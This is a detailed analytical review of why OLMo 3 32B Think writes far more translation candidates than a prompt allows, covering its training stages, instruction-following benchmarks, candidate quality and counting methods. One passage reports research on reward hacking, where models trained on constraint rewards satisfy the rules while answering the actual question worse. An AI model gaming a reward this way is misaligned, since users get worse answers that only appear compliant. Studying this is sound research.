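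About 16% of the 2.25 million examples in the SFT stage were exercises in following instructions precisely. Another model, QwQ-32B, wrote the answers, and Ai2 kept only those that a program had verified as correct. The SFT version was therefore trained on many examples of obeying exact constraints, but it still went over the limit on translations, and the later stages made this fault worse.

Ai2 used 200,000 prompts for DPO, with Qwen3-32B writing the better answer in each pair and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B writing the worse one. Qwen3-32B averaged only 2.94 candidates in the translation test, so Ai2's model wasn't learning to prefer answers from a model that habitually gives too many. But DPO trains a model on the difference between the two answers. If the better answers were usually more thorough, Ai2's model may have learned to write answers more thorough than either.

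The RL stage used 104,869 prompts in mathematics, coding, general chat and instruction following. The instruction-following prompts, 29% of the total, had up to five constraints each. An answer received a reward of 1 if it met every constraint and 0 otherwise. Ai2 also tried a reward for controlling length, but dropped it because it didn't improve results on other tests.

Little of this training was in languages other than English. Aya, a multilingual collection, supplied 4.3% of the SFT prompts and 2.0% of the DPO prompts. The RL data had no multilingual collection, and Ai2 used only English prompts from WildChat, one of its chat sources. Ai2's web page for the version after DPO and before RL, *Olmo 3 32B Think DPO*, lists English as the model's language. The later stages therefore gave the model very little practice in the 54 locales of the translation test.

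### How programs check number limits

The constraints in the RL prompts come partly from IFEval (Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark with 25 kinds of constraint, such as a number of words or bullet points, each checked by a short program. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) added 29 kinds for training, which Ai2 also used. It set aside another 58 for a new benchmark, IFBench, so that models couldn't do well just by practicing the tested constraints.

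*AM-Thinking-v1* (2025) includes an example of the input to the IFEval program. The prompt asks for tips on managing stress, with at least three bullet points and fewer than 100 words. The program receives the answer, a label for each constraint and the numbers to check. The word-count entry contains 100 and the relation "less than". The bullet-point entry contains only the number 3, with no field for "at least", so whoever writes the program has to decide in advance whether five bullet points are acceptable. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reuses the same bullet-point program in a benchmark that combines many instructions.

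A range is just as easy to check. The program in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) splits a text at line breaks and checks whether the number of paragraphs is within a range, such as two to three. A program for the translation limit could count the complete pairs of tags and accept any number from two to five.

IFBench reports a strict score for the answer as written and a loose score that also checks the answer with its first or last line removed, so that a polite introduction doesn't make it fail. If a prompt asks for five translations and the answer has a sixth on its last line, it could still pass the loose check.

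A model that learns to obey one kind of limit may not obey another. Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on numbers outside the range used in the test, for example a maximum of 20 to 40 sentences when the test asked for 1 to 20. These models did worse than those trained on the tested range, while models trained on a wider range that included it did about as well or better. Leaving all length constraints out of training also lowered IFEval scores noticeably, whereas leaving out constraints on capital letters made almost no difference. Rewards for limiting sentences or bullet points may therefore have done little to teach models to limit translations, which are longer and have comments between them.

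### Better scores, but more surplus candidates

*Olmo 3* reports IFEval and IFBench scores after each training stage. The table lists these scores alongside the average number of candidates that Marmonier and colleagues found.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | Candidates per completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think after SFT | 83.9% | 37.0% | 5.21 |
| After DPO | 80.6% | 34.4% | not tested |
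| After RL | 89.0% | 47.6% | 16.41 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think, with longer RL | 93.8% | 68.1% | not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.5% | 37.3% | 2.94 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.4% | 37.1% | 2.93 |

Scores fell slightly after DPO, then rose well above their starting point after RL. A summary table in the same report shows a smaller drop, with IFEval at 83.7% after SFT and 82.3% after DPO. On both benchmarks, the finished OLMo-32B follows precise instructions better than its SFT version and both Qwen models, yet it wrote by far the most candidates. Good scores on these benchmarks are evidently a poor guide to whether a model will respect a limit on translations.

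RL usually makes models better at following constraints that a program can check. In *VerIF* (2025), it improved performance on most types of IFEval constraint, especially types that had appeared in training, such as length. Pyatkin and colleagues' RL training improved an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model much less on IFBench's counting constraints (from 45.3% to 53.1%) than on its constraints about words (from 7.0% to 48.1%) or format (from 35.2% to 64.3%).

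Rewarding models for meeting constraints can also make their answers worse. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that must not use any word twice. Most models write a sensible recipe but break the rule, while models trained on constraints tend to follow the rule but write a worse recipe. After RL, the Tülu model's score on a test of general chat fell from 33.5 to 21.3. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports that other models trained this way also tend to satisfy the constraints but answer the question less well. To avoid this, Ai2 added rewards from a second model that judged the quality of chat answers.

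A model with this problem would be expected to write between two and five translations but take less care over their quality. OLMo-32B instead exceeded the limit, so the reward for obeying constraints is unlikely to be the direct cause. If RL did cause the surplus, the surplus was probably a side effect of something else in that stage.

### What else could explain the rise

RL training may also cause a model's behavior to drift. Many RL methods limit this by penalizing a model for moving too far from its starting version. Ai2 left this penalty out to allow freer changes, and reports that training stayed stable without it. Behavior that no reward covered, such as when to stop revising a Latvian translation, could still have changed without anyone noticing. In the RL run for Ai2's 7-billion-parameter model, average reply length dipped at first and then slowly increased.

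DPO is as plausible a cause as RL on the published evidence. Ait Hou and colleagues found that OLMo 2's errors in counting lists changed between its base, DPO and final versions, so RL isn't the only stage that can affect how a model handles numbers. They had to leave out the SFT version because it almost always refused to answer with a number.

The two sets of measurements may also cover different parts of the reply. Ai2 removes the reasoning text before scoring IFEval and IFBench, so those scores apply only to the final answer. The translation counts may include tagged drafts in the reasoning. If RL taught the model to draft more versions before answering, its count could rise while its final answers stayed within the limit. That would explain why the benchmark scores and the counts suggest opposite effects, but the completions need to be checked to confirm it.

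The candidate count may also understate the SFT version's failure. The SFT version wrote 19,072 candidates longer than 450 tokens, while the finished model wrote 3,592, despite writing three times as many candidates overall. Long source texts can't explain this, because the SFT version produced only 91 translations of that length when asked for one translation of each of the same segments. Some of its long candidates may contain repeated text, and others may be several translations that the extraction program merged because a closing tag was missing. The later training may therefore have changed the form of the failure, from a few very long candidates to many short ones, as well as its extent. Comparing the total length of the completions would help to show how much.

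The threefold difference might also shrink under sampling, for which the finished model has no published count. Both versions come from a single training run, and a second run with the same method might have produced a different gap.

Running two public models would test most of this with little effort. The first is the version between DPO and RL. If it averages about five candidates, the rise came during RL, and if it averages about sixteen, DPO was enough to cause it. The second is Olmo 3.1 32B Think, for which Ai2 continued the same RL run from 750 to 2,300 steps. If RL steadily weakens the model's ability to stop at the right point, this version should exceed the limit even more. If it stays within the limit, the surplus may have been temporary, or the additional training on constraints may have fixed it. Until someone runs these tests, RL is a plausible but unconfirmed cause.

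### Number limits in newer benchmarks

IFEval has become so easy that it no longer separates the best models, and researchers have built harder tests. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 54 of the 58 IFBench constraints and spreads one to three of them over a conversation with four to ten user messages. It scores only the final response, which must satisfy every constraint. To rule out impossible combinations, it includes only tasks that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 solved within eight attempts.

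Of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 48.4% of tasks, and the average was 25.1%. Newer models were available by late 2026, so these scores don't show the best that AI could do at that time. The scores also combine count limits with other constraints, such as required keywords, so a model could be much better at obeying count limits than its score suggests.

With three constraints, most models kept only about a third of the success rate they had with one. The translation prompt also made several demands at once, so a model that can meet each one alone may still fail to meet them all together.

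Xu and colleagues also found that models broke constraints from early in the conversation no more often than recent ones, and that longer conversations had no detectable effect. This counts against the idea that OLMo-32B loses track of the limit simply because it lies further back with each new candidate. But the evidence is indirect, because the study tested how well a model retains a constraint up to the start of its final response, whereas OLMo-32B has to retain one throughout a long response.

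*LIFT* (2026) reports scores by type of constraint. The category closest to a count limit is lists, which may cover layout as well as number. Mid-level models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 fall behind the leaders on lists and tables. The benchmark also measures how scores change as other parts of a document carry more constraints. Kimi K3's score barely changed and GPT-5.5's fell by 1.5% at each step, while the much smaller GPT-5 nano's fell by 5.5%. Stronger models seem better at keeping separate instructions from interfering with each other.

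The wording of a limit also affects how often models obey it. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) keeps the model, task, number and checking program the same and changes only how the prompt expresses the constraint. This changed how often models complied with exact word counts, and the researchers extended the test to keywords and ranges. Marmonier and colleagues used a single wording for their limit, so OLMo-32B might do better with another, and the gap between its two versions might be larger or smaller.

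### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning text could help a model obey a limit by giving it space to plan its answer and check the number. It could also make obedience less likely, because a longer reply gives the model more chances to lose track or fall into a loop. The revision task can't show which effect is stronger, since all six models reasoned before answering.

The single-translation task offers limited evidence about the effect of reasoning, because it includes runs of the Gemma and Qwen models with and without it. The Qwen models always produced a translation that the program could extract. Gemma4-31B failed to do so in 33 of 51,840 replies without reasoning and in 858 with it. Even the higher figure is below 2%. Reasoning may not have caused the increase, because the prompts and token caps also differed.

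Results from instruction-following benchmarks are more favorable to reasoning. In *Olmo 3*, Qwen3-32B scored 31.3% on IFBench without reasoning and 37.3% with it. Its IFEval score fell from 87.5% to 86.5%, which is about the usual variation between runs. Xu and colleagues found a bigger improvement on their harder tasks, from 22.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3.5 27B. On this evidence, reasoning helps most when a prompt combines constraints that are difficult to meet together. A limit of two to five translations is a simple constraint, so the benefit might be small.

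Reasoning has less consistent effects on lists. In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) asked 34 models questions whose answers are lists of three to ten facts, such as the songs that earned an artist a particular nomination. Reasoning consistently made the facts more accurate, but its effect on format depended on the model family.

Their format score requires at least three items and has no upper limit, so it catches lists that are too short but not over-generation. Extra items lower a separate accuracy score because they match nothing in the reference answer, but most questions don't tell the model how many items to give. A model could improve its format score by writing more items, and this tendency would make it worse at stopping after five translations.

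## How good the surplus candidates are

Marmonier and colleagues suspect that many of the OLMo models' extra translations are "low quality or hallucinated noise", because few of the candidates meet strict quality thresholds and many are flagged as too long.

Neither sign is strong evidence of how good the surplus candidates are. The quality counts cover everything a model wrote, including its first drafts, and the OLMo models translate badly into many of the 54 locales even when they write only one translation. Flags appear on 7.1% of OLMo-32B-SFT's candidates but only 0.4% of OLMo-32B's, even though OLMo-32B wrote far more surplus. The share is 1.9% for Qwen3-8B, which mostly kept to the limit.

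### Compared with a single translation

The models also translated the same segments once each, which gives a baseline for their ordinary quality. The table shows how many translations scored 5 or better on MetricX-24, the cut-off used in the paper's own analysis. All the models reasoned before answering. The percentages were calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Asked for one translation | Asked for two to five |
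|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 81.7% | 79.1% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 67.2% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.0% | 38.5% |
| OLMo-32B-SFT | 27.8% | 30.8% |
| OLMo-32B | 29.2% | 22.0% |

Professional human translations passed 85.9% of the time, although the metric compared them with edited versions of themselves, which works in their favor.

Five of the six models did about as well when asked for several translations as when asked for one. OLMo-32B's failure rate rose from 71% with one translation to 78% with several, so most of its low quality reflects a general weakness in translation.

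The steep drop at strict thresholds has the same explanation. Of OLMo-32B's candidates that scored 7 or better, 30% also scored 3 or better, compared with 33% for its single translations.

### An estimate for the candidates after the fifth

The paper doesn't report scores for surplus candidates separately, but subtraction gives an estimate. Across all six models, 636,009 greedy candidates scored 5 or better, and 486,928 of these were in the first five positions. That leaves 149,081 passing candidates among the 738,848 that came later, or 20.2%.

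The fairest comparison is with earlier candidates from the models that wrote the surplus. If Gemma and Qwen never went past five, all the surplus came from the two OLMo models. Subtracting it from their total output leaves 359,067 candidates in positions one to five, of which 121,485 (33.8%) passed. The same subtraction works for the two other reported thresholds.

| Candidates from the two OLMo models (estimated) | 7 or better | 5 or better | 3 or better |
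|---|---|---|---|
| Positions one to five | 52.3% | 33.8% | 16.6% |
| After the fifth | 32.3% | 20.2% | 9.6% |

The surplus candidates are clearly worse than the earlier ones, passing each threshold about 60% as often. But a fifth of them still meet the paper's cut-off, so "noise" is too sweeping a description.

These estimates are fairly robust to small errors in their assumptions. They exclude candidates flagged as too long, but even if all the flagged OLMo candidates were in the first five positions and failed, the share passing there would fall only to 31.8%. If Gemma and Qwen wrote some of the surplus, the true gap is probably larger, because their candidates usually pass more often than OLMo's. Removing their candidates would lower the share for the surplus and raise the share for the first five.

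In a separate comparison, OLMo-32B also fell further behind its SFT version at later positions. Its average score was 0.6 points worse at the second position and 2.3 points worse at the fifth. With all positions pooled, the difference was 3.9 points, larger than at any of the first five, which suggests that OLMo-32B's later candidates were worse still.

The scores may be somewhat unfair to later candidates. MetricX-24 compared each translation with a human reference, and Marmonier and colleagues acknowledge that this favors wording close to the reference. A late candidate that is accurate but unusually phrased could lose points. This probably explains at most a small part of the fall from 34% to 20%.

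### Why averages by position mislead

Marmonier and colleagues also report the average score for each of the first five positions. (Lower scores are better.)

| Model | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 3.50 | 3.35 | 3.49 | 3.76 | 4.10 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 4.91 | 4.72 | 4.92 | 5.25 | 5.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.08 | 6.15 | 5.77 | 5.55 | 4.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.73 | 7.70 | 7.78 | 6.69 | 4.73 |
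| OLMo-32B-SFT | 8.46 | 8.09 | 7.87 | 7.69 | 7.42 |
| OLMo-32B | 9.31 | 8.67 | 8.79 | 9.27 | 9.71 |

Qwen3-8B seems to improve greatly by its fifth attempt, but the averages for the first and fifth attempts cover different segments. The first covers nearly all segments, while the fifth covers only those on which the model reached a fifth attempt, and most completions ended before then. If the remaining segments were mostly in languages that the model translates well, the average would rise even if no revision changed a word.

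Suppose half the segments are easy and score 3, and the other half are hard and score 12.5, for an average of 7.75. If four easy segments reach the fifth position for every hard one, the average there is 4.9.

Pooling the models exaggerates how much quality declines at later positions. The share of all candidates scoring 5 or better fell from 52.6% at the third position to 36.4% at the fifth, but much of this fall probably occurred because Gemma and Qwen had stopped, so a larger share of the candidates came from OLMo.

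The comparison between the first and second positions is the most trustworthy, because almost every completion has both. One revision helps a little on average. The average score rose from the first position to the second for five of the six models, by 0.6 points for OLMo-32B and by less for the others, and fell slightly for Qwen3-32B.

The same problem affects the estimate for the surplus, since long completions may be more common in languages the OLMo models write badly. Suppose a model writes five candidates per completion in an easy language, where 55% pass, and twenty in a hard one, where 15% pass. Even if quality never changes within a completion, 35% of the first five candidates would pass, but only 15% of the later ones.

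The gap between 33.8% and 20.2% therefore doesn't prove that a model's translations get worse as it continues. Testing that requires comparing early and late candidates from the same completion, which the paper's data should allow.

### Languages the models write badly

The quality of OLMo-32B's translations varies widely by language. On a scale where 25 is the worst score, its single translations averaged 4.6 in Mandarin as used in Taiwan and 6.2 in German, but 18.3 in Zulu, 19.7 in Estonian and 21.8 in Latvian. The Latvian output is close to useless, and asking for more candidates gives the model more chances to produce similarly poor text.

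Translating out of English, as all the models in this test did, is usually the harder direction for languages with little training data. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, tested commercial systems on 36 languages using chrF++, which measures how many short character and word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. GPT-5.4 scored 60.7 from Amharic into English and 31.5 from English into Amharic. Scores in different languages aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern was similar across systems and strongest for languages with few resources. A model may therefore understand the English source and still be unable to translate it well.

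Asking for several translations may make this weakness worse. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes training a smaller translation model on a larger model's translations, with several for each sentence. When the larger model generated them without random sampling, quality declined in languages it was poorly adapted to. Those translations weren't successive revisions, so the finding applies only indirectly to OLMo.

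But weak languages don't explain everything. In French, OLMo-32B-SFT's single translations averaged 4.9 and Qwen3-8B's averaged 3.9. In the sampled completions, only 41.5% of OLMo-32B-SFT's candidates scored 5 or better, compared with 70.0% of Qwen3-8B's, a large difference for two models only one point apart on single translations. OLMo-32B-SFT wrote twice as many candidates per completion, so its surplus may have lowered that share. Sampling at a temperature of 1 may also have hurt its translations more. The two explanations are hard to separate without a breakdown by position.

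### What another revision adds

A model revising its own translation usually has only the source text and the knowledge of the language it started with, and must find its own mistakes. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the first one or two revisions can improve the translation, after which quality levels off or falls.

In *Feedback as an Interface*, Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026) had seven models of 7 to 27 billion parameters translate parliamentary sentences between English, German, Spanish and Chinese. They measured quality with xCOMET, an automatic score that they report from 0 to 100, where higher is better. Simply asking for a second version raised the score by 0.39 points. When each model first evaluated its own translation and then revised it using that evaluation, the average fell from 83.46 to 81.40, and only one model improved.

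That second procedure resembles the translation test, where the model had to assess each candidate before writing the next. But the test's prompt asked for brief assessments, which may have helped. Liu and colleagues found that short feedback lowered scores less than detailed feedback did, with averages of 83.30 and 80.67 respectively.

A second round of feedback and revision with three of the models lowered the average by another 3.2 points when it used the evaluators' original comments. With shortened comments the average fell by only 0.9, but those translations had started the second round lower, and both versions ended at about the same level. The second round therefore didn't reverse the earlier loss, but there is little sign of a steady decline either.

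Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, report better results over four rounds. They tested nine models on literary texts in seven language pairs, using another language model to mark errors and calculate a score out of 100. When the models translated a whole document and then revised it segment by segment, all nine improved their scores, by 1.9 to 7.0 points. Most of the gain came in the first two rounds, and no model's score changed by more than about one point between the second and fourth.

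This is good evidence that a third or fourth version isn't necessarily worse than the first. But the models were generally stronger than OLMo and worked with widely used languages. A program also ran each round separately, so stopping didn't depend on the model.

Revision mainly improved style. Professional evaluators rated output from four of the models as more fluent after revision, but slightly less accurate for three of them. In a direct comparison of DeepSeek-V3's drafts and revisions, excluding ties, translators preferred the revised version 97.5% of the time for fluency and 76.1% for accuracy. If a model has misunderstood a sentence, more revisions may make the translation more fluent without correcting the mistake.

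Tan and colleagues also checked whether the models revised the words they had been least confident about, but a confidence-based measure predicted which words would change no better than chance. The models seem to rewrite broadly toward the kind of text they tend to produce, rather than looking for particular errors as a human editor would.

Reasoning between versions might help. In *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*, Li, Ji and Tiedemann (2025) asked Qwen3 models to correct their own translations. Models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters often didn't improve the draft when they corrected it without reasoning, but consistently did after up to 500 or 1,000 tokens of reasoning. In the translation test, the models could reason at length before the first candidate, but the prompt called for only a brief assessment before each later one, so the later revisions may have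 been closer to corrections written without reasoning.

Li and colleagues also made eight models reason past the point where they would have stopped, by inserting the word "wait" once when a model was about to end its reasoning. The reasoning became longer, often by 100 to 200 tokens, and 55 of 64 average translation scores dropped. They conclude that a model's own stopping point is a useful sign that it has reasoned enough. OLMo-32B continued without any such insertion, so its stopping point may be a less useful sign.

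### Drift away from the source

Marmonier and colleagues' main finding on revision is that translations become less literal from one candidate to the next. The averages over all languages support a general downward trend, but the decline isn't strict for every model, as they claim it is. In French, OLMo-32B-SFT's literalness index under greedy decoding was 0.620 at the third candidate and 0.623 at the fifth.

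A freer translation could be a sign of drift, where each version follows the wording of the previous one and loses some of the source's meaning. Tan and colleagues found some evidence of this in DeepSeek-V3. They calculated the probability the model assigned to its translations, both on their own and given the source. After segment-by-segment revision, the translations were more probable on their own and less probable given the source. Both changes grew only slightly after the first of the four rounds.

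Such drift can make a translation more fluent but less accurate. When DeepSeek-V3 had to improve the translation without seeing the original, while keeping its meaning, fluency rose by 2.0 points and accuracy fell by 3.8.

The fall in literalness is weaker evidence of drift than it seems, because literalness was measured only on candidates scoring 5 or better. A candidate that had strayed far from the source would usually score below 5 and be excluded. The trend therefore shows that later good candidates are freer, which can be an improvement, since the professional human translations were freer than those of most models. Like the quality averages, the trend also compares different sets of segments at each position.

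The early plateau in OLMo-32B's French output is also hard to square with steady drift, at least up to the fifth candidate.

### Copied errors and repeated candidates

A mistake in the first candidate can persist in all the later ones, because the model can see its earlier versions and may change only the words around the mistake. Tan and colleagues found that the starting draft has a lasting influence, but a modest one when the reviser is strong. DeepSeek-V3 raised a weak model's drafts from 64.8 to 88.3 points in three rounds, and reached 89.8 when it started from its own drafts.

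The quality of the reviser mattered more, and a weak reviser can make good translations worse. When the weak model, Qwen2.5-14B, revised DeepSeek-V3's drafts, their score fell from 85.7 to 75.9 in one round and then stayed at about that level.

The OLMo models have this problem too. When Marmonier and colleagues gave them professional human translations to correct, OLMo-32B made the translations worse on average, raising the score from 3.0 to 5.1 (lower is better). In Latvian the score rose from 5.2 to 12.3. The model rewrote 98% of the human translations that already scored 5 or better. If it treats its own drafts the same way, it may discard good candidates as readily as bad ones.

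But a weak reviser should do less damage to its own drafts, which are already at its level. Qwen2.5-14B gained 2.8 points over four rounds of revising its own work. This suggests that OLMo-32B's later candidates should be about as good as its early ones, so the low quality of the surplus probably has another cause as well. The longest completions may be in the languages the model handles worst, or quality may break down somewhere after the fourth or fifth version, which is further than these studies went.

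Seeing earlier candidates does not always lower the quality of later ones. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) compared independent runs with two other methods, in which the model either listed all its candidates in a single pass or wrote them one at a time with the earlier ones in view. Both methods gave more varied responses than independent runs, at comparable quality. The study covers language-model responses in general, so its results may not hold for translation into a language the model handles poorly.

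Exact repetition affects the estimates differently. A copy has the same score as the original, so a loop doesn't lower quality, but it multiplies whatever the model was repeating. If a completion contains two different drafts and then a hundred copies of a third, 97 of its 102 candidates are surplus, and all 97 have the same score.

The 149,081 surplus candidates that passed may therefore contain far fewer distinct translations, and so may those that failed. A few loops of bad translations could account for much of the gap between early and late candidates. Removing duplicates before calculating the shares would show how large this effect is.

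### Poor, repeated and hallucinated candidates

"Low quality or hallucinated noise" covers several faults with different consequences. A poor candidate translates the source with errors that an editor might be able to correct. A repeated candidate may be good but adds nothing to the set. A hallucinated candidate contains invented content, which can mislead a reader who doesn't know the original language. One candidate can have all three faults.

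Marmonier and colleagues didn't label the surplus by hand, and MetricX-24 can't separate these cases. A score of 18 could mean a clumsy attempt, text in the wrong language or a fluent sentence about something else. (Other automatic tools can help to tell them apart, as a later section explains.)

"Repetition" can also mean either writing the same complete translation again or repeating words or phrases within one translation. Vasileva and Sim discuss an established classification of hallucinations that calls the second kind oscillatory. The other types are strongly and fully detached from the source. Vasileva and Sim add that language models also produce translations that are only partly or minimally detached.

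*Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) defines hallucination much more broadly, including any failure to follow the translation instruction, such as refusing to translate or writing in the wrong language. By that definition, an excellent sixth translation could count as a hallucination because the prompt allowed only five. A hallucination rate for surplus candidates would therefore mean little unless the definition was given with it.

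Hand-labeled hallucination rates from other tests suggest that most failing candidates may be poor translations rather than inventions. In *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025), five models translated between Bangla and Sylheti, a language variety with few digital resources. Annotators checked 200 sentences in each direction for content that was hallucinated or inconsistent with the source. The rate was typically 15 to 17% with ordinary prompts and about 13% with a prompt that included guidance on the dialect.

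About 80% of the OLMo surplus fell short of the cut-off, so hallucination would not explain most of the failures even if it were twice as common as in Sylheti. The comparison is rough because the Sylheti annotators judged single translations from other models. Hallucination could be more common in a long, looping completion or in a language the model can barely write. Bansal and colleagues found BLEU scores below 5 for some systems translating into languages such as Dinka, and take scores that low from language models as a sign of hallucination.

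Hallucination can also affect single words in an otherwise faithful translation. Castilho, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Fluency*, looked for invented words in Irish translations of two science news articles and a technical talk. They counted 21 from GPT-4 and 52 from its smaller Mini version (0.86 and 2.14 per 1,000 tokens). Some of these words follow Irish grammar. GPT-4 translated "tends to" as "tendeann", which adds a correct Irish verb ending to an English stem.

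In a pilot test, general news texts produced no invented words, while scientific and medical texts did. The rate therefore depends on the subject as well as the language. A candidate with one invented word could be classed as poor or as hallucinated, and anyone labeling the surplus by hand would have to choose between the two before counting.

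## Counting candidates, and what a surplus does to scores

Every count of surplus candidates depends on the program that extracts candidates from the model's reply. Two researchers who run different programs on the same reply can disagree about whether the model broke the limit.

### From a reply to a list of candidates

A typical extraction program reads the completion from the start, looks for an opening tag, and saves the text between it and the next closing tag. It then removes spaces and line breaks from both ends, discards the entry if nothing is left, and numbers the remaining entries in order. Any comparison of first and fifth candidates uses these numbers.

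Discarding empty entries matters for the prompt that Marmonier and colleagues used, because its last line contains an empty pair of tags. A model that repeats this line in its reasoning text produces an empty candidate. The prompt also has tags around placeholders such as "your translation here". If a model quotes one, a program will save it as a translation unless a rule excludes it.

If the last candidate has no closing tag, perhaps because the reply reached the token cap, the program finds no complete pair of tags and drops the text. If an earlier candidate has no closing tag, the program reads on to the next one and saves two translations, with the assessment between them, as one candidate. A greedy search pattern, which matches as much text as possible, returns everything from the first opening tag to the last closing tag as a single candidate.

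### One reply, four counts

Four reasonable rules for counting candidates can give four different counts for the same reply. Suppose the limit is two to five translations. In its reasoning text, a model quotes the placeholder and tries out two drafts, all in complete pairs of tags. Its answer then has four complete candidates, the fourth identical to the third, and a fifth with no closing tag.

| What the program counts | Count | Over the limit of five? |
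|---|---|---|
| Opening tags in the whole reply | 8 | Yes |
| Complete pairs in the whole reply | 7 | Yes |
| Complete pairs in the answer | 4 | No |
| Distinct texts in complete pairs in the answer | 3 | No |

The third rule is the best test of whether the model obeyed the limit, because the user asked for two to five translations in the answer, and drafts are part of the reasoning. Including the unfinished candidate would raise the count to five, which is still allowed. So whether this reply passes depends only on whether the program removes the reasoning text before counting.

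The number of distinct texts shows how many options the user received. It is a poor test of whether a model followed the prompt when repeats are allowed, as they were here, because the model could write the same sentence thirty times and pass.

The choice of rule also changes the candidates' positions. If the program counts all seven pairs, the placeholder becomes the first candidate and the first real answer becomes the fourth. The last two candidates in the answer, its third and fourth, become surplus. Average scores by position would then mix drafts, placeholders and answers. Marmonier and colleagues don't state whether they excluded tags inside the reasoning text, so their counts could follow the second rule or the third.

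Filters applied after extraction can also change the result. The paper gives two totals for the revision task, 1,895,372 candidates in an appendix and 1,866,117 in the main text. The difference is exactly the 29,255 candidates flagged as too long. Removing them barely changes the mean for most models, and OLMo-32B's falls only from 16.41 to 16.34. But OLMo-32B-SFT's mean falls from 5.21 to 4.84, from just above the limit to just below it. If some of the long texts are several translations merged by a missing tag, removing them hides part of the surplus. A published count should therefore come with the rules used for reasoning text, unclosed tags, duplicates and overlong candidates.

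### Five measures of over-generation

Once the rule is fixed, there are several ways to summarize the counts. Suppose a test has *C* completions and *N* candidates in total, completion *i* contains *n*ᵢ candidates, and the upper limit is *L*.

- The mean per completion is *N*/*C*.
- The share of completions over the limit is the number with *n*ᵢ > *L*, divided by *C*.
- The surplus share is the sum of *n*ᵢ − *L* over those completions, divided by *N*.
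- The median is the middle count when the completions are in order of size.
- The maximum is the largest count in any completion.

Two invented models with the same mean number of candidates show how the other measures differ. Each writes ten completions under a limit of five candidates. Model A writes three candidates in nine completions and 73 in the tenth, while model B writes ten candidates in every completion.

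| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean per completion | 10 | 10 |
| Completions over the limit | 10% | 100% |
| Surplus share of all candidates | 68% | 50% |
| Median | 3 | 10 |
| Maximum | 73 | 10 |

Model A usually keeps to the limit but occasionally gives far too many translations, whereas model B always exceeds it. The share of completions over the limit matters most to someone who sends a model one sentence at a time, while the mean and the surplus share matter more to someone who pays for every token. The maximum helps to find replies stuck in a loop, especially alongside a record of which replies reached the token cap.

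Of these measures, Marmonier and colleagues published only the mean. Researchers could calculate the others from the released outputs.

The mean number of candidates per completion must include completions with no candidates. If eight completions contain three candidates each and two contain none, the mean is 2.4, but skipping the empty ones gives 3. When the limit is a range, the share of completions below its lower end is also worth reporting, because a model that often gives one translation and sometimes nine can still have a mean within the range.

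Researchers already report the share of outputs that have related faults. *Yes-MT's Submission to the Low-Resource Indic Language Translation Shared Task* (2025) reports unnecessary text around the translation in 66% of outputs when the prompt contained no examples and in 0.18% when it contained ten. This measure is easy to understand, but it counts an output with one stray sentence the same as an output with a page of analysis. A measure of size, such as the median number of extra words, would reflect the difference in length.

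### Why a perfect extraction rate can hide extra translations

When Marmonier and colleagues asked for one translation per segment, both OLMo models had an extraction rate of 100%. This rate doesn't establish that the models give the right number of translations when the request is simple.

The extraction rate is the number of segments with a non-empty translation, divided by the 51,840 segments that should have one. A reply with sixteen translations counts the same as a reply with one, so OLMo-32B could have written sixteen translations of every segment and still had a rate of 100%. The near-perfect rates therefore show only that the models used the tags, though Marmonier and colleagues take them as a sign of "robust instruction following". Counting every pair of tags in the same replies would show whether the models also stopped after one translation.

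If a reply contains several translations, the program has to choose one to score. Keeping the first worked well for Bawden and Yvon, whose model went on to translate into other languages. It would have been the wrong choice for the model that wrote "Surprisingly" for "Not surprisingly" and then corrected itself. If the reply includes reasoning text, the first pair of tags may also contain only a rough draft. Keeping the last translation is risky too, because a model may make a good translation worse by revising it.

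### How a few long replies can dominate an average

Suppose the 27 candidates in model A's nine normal completions all have a MetricX-24 score of 4, and the 73 in the runaway completion all score 20 (lower is better). The average over all candidates, called the pooled mean, is

(27 × 4 + 73 × 20) / 100 = 15.68.

Averaging within each completion first and then across completions gives

(9 × 4 + 1 × 20) / 10 = 5.6.

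The first result suggests a nearly useless translator, and the second a fairly good one that occasionally fails. Both calculations are correct. The pooled mean describes a candidate drawn at random from all the candidates, which is useful to someone who plans to store or train on everything. The mean per completion describes the result for a typical source text, which is usually what people want to know when they compare translation models.

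This difference affects the comparison of OLMo-32B with its SFT version in the 54-language test. The 3.9-point gap that Marmonier and colleagues attribute to RL pools all candidates. The gap is only 0.9 points for first candidates and 0.4 points when the models translate each segment once. Pooling gives a completion with fifty candidates ten times the weight of one with five, so the result depends on how many candidates the models produce as well as how well they translate. Part of the larger gap may reflect a real decline in the quality of later candidates, but the 0.4-point gap for single translations is the better guide to the models' ability.

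Marmonier and colleagues tested the pooled difference by bootstrap resampling, which recalculates a result on many random redraws of the data to see how much it varies by chance. They found the difference highly significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the test doesn't correct the weighting, because long completions keep the same influence in each redraw of the pooled set.

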